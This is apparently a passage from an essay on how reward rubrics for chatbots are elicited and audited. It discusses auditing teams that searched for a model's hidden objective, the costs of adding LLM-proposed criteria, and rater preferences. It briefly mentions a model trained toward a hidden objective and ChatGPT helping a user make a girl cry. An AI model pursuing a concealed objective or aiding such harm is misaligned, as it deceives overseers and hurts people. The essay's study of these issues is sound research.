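Access to the training data may have helped more than it usually would, because some of the documents described the errors outright. With only four teams, it is also hard to tell how much access mattered and how much skill did. Still, most people who rate chatbots are in the fourth team's position, and they usually have far less time and no reason to suspect a hidden fault.

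The teams were looking for an unknown cause of bad behaviour, not for a value they lacked. Once they understood the objective, they could see what was wrong with it. Researchers could use the same design to test for forgotten values by planting a privacy violation and telling the teams only to assess the model's quality, but they could not use it to test for unformed values, because a team that saw nothing wrong with the planted behaviour would have no reason to report it.

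### What it costs to look for more

Each method produces some useless suggestions. In RARE, about 20% of the rounds that replaced criteria still left all eight scripts with full marks. Useless criteria like these do little harm, but wrong ones can misdirect training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* prints new criteria about protecting neurons beside a request for a way to synthesise a chemical. This may be only a mistake in the figure, but a model trained on those criteria would earn points for discussing neurons in an answer about chemistry.

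Shao and colleagues note that without pruning, the number of criteria would grow steadily throughout training. Adding eight criteria to a rubric that has ten nearly doubles the work of grading and reduces the influence of each criterion. If all criteria have equal weight, a reply that leaks a diagnosis loses a tenth of its marks under the old rubric and an eighteenth under the new one.

Someone also has to decide whether a new criterion counts. Bond and colleagues let each student decide, which makes sense when the decision affects mainly the student. OpenAI compares its judges' findings with a document it wrote, though Sheahan says the findings can also expose gaps in that document. In the three training methods, a language model proposes the criteria, which can affect training without any person approving them.

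Different groups of raters reward different things, so letting raters decide which criteria to accept would not settle the question. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares several collections of ratings and finds that votes from a public site for comparing chatbots do not appear to favour politeness, although the other collections do. The votes also do not actively encourage replies that are less harmful or that raise ethical considerations. A developer who accepted only criteria that these votes support might leave out harm.

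*Beyond Preferences* proposes combining the reasons people give for particular choices with general statements of what they want from AI. The reasons in the dataset it examined emphasise direct, correct answers, and the general statements add concerns that such reasons can miss. But both come from people who rate or use chatbots. None of these methods would have consulted the girl whom ChatGPT helped to make cry, although she could have named the missing criterion immediately.
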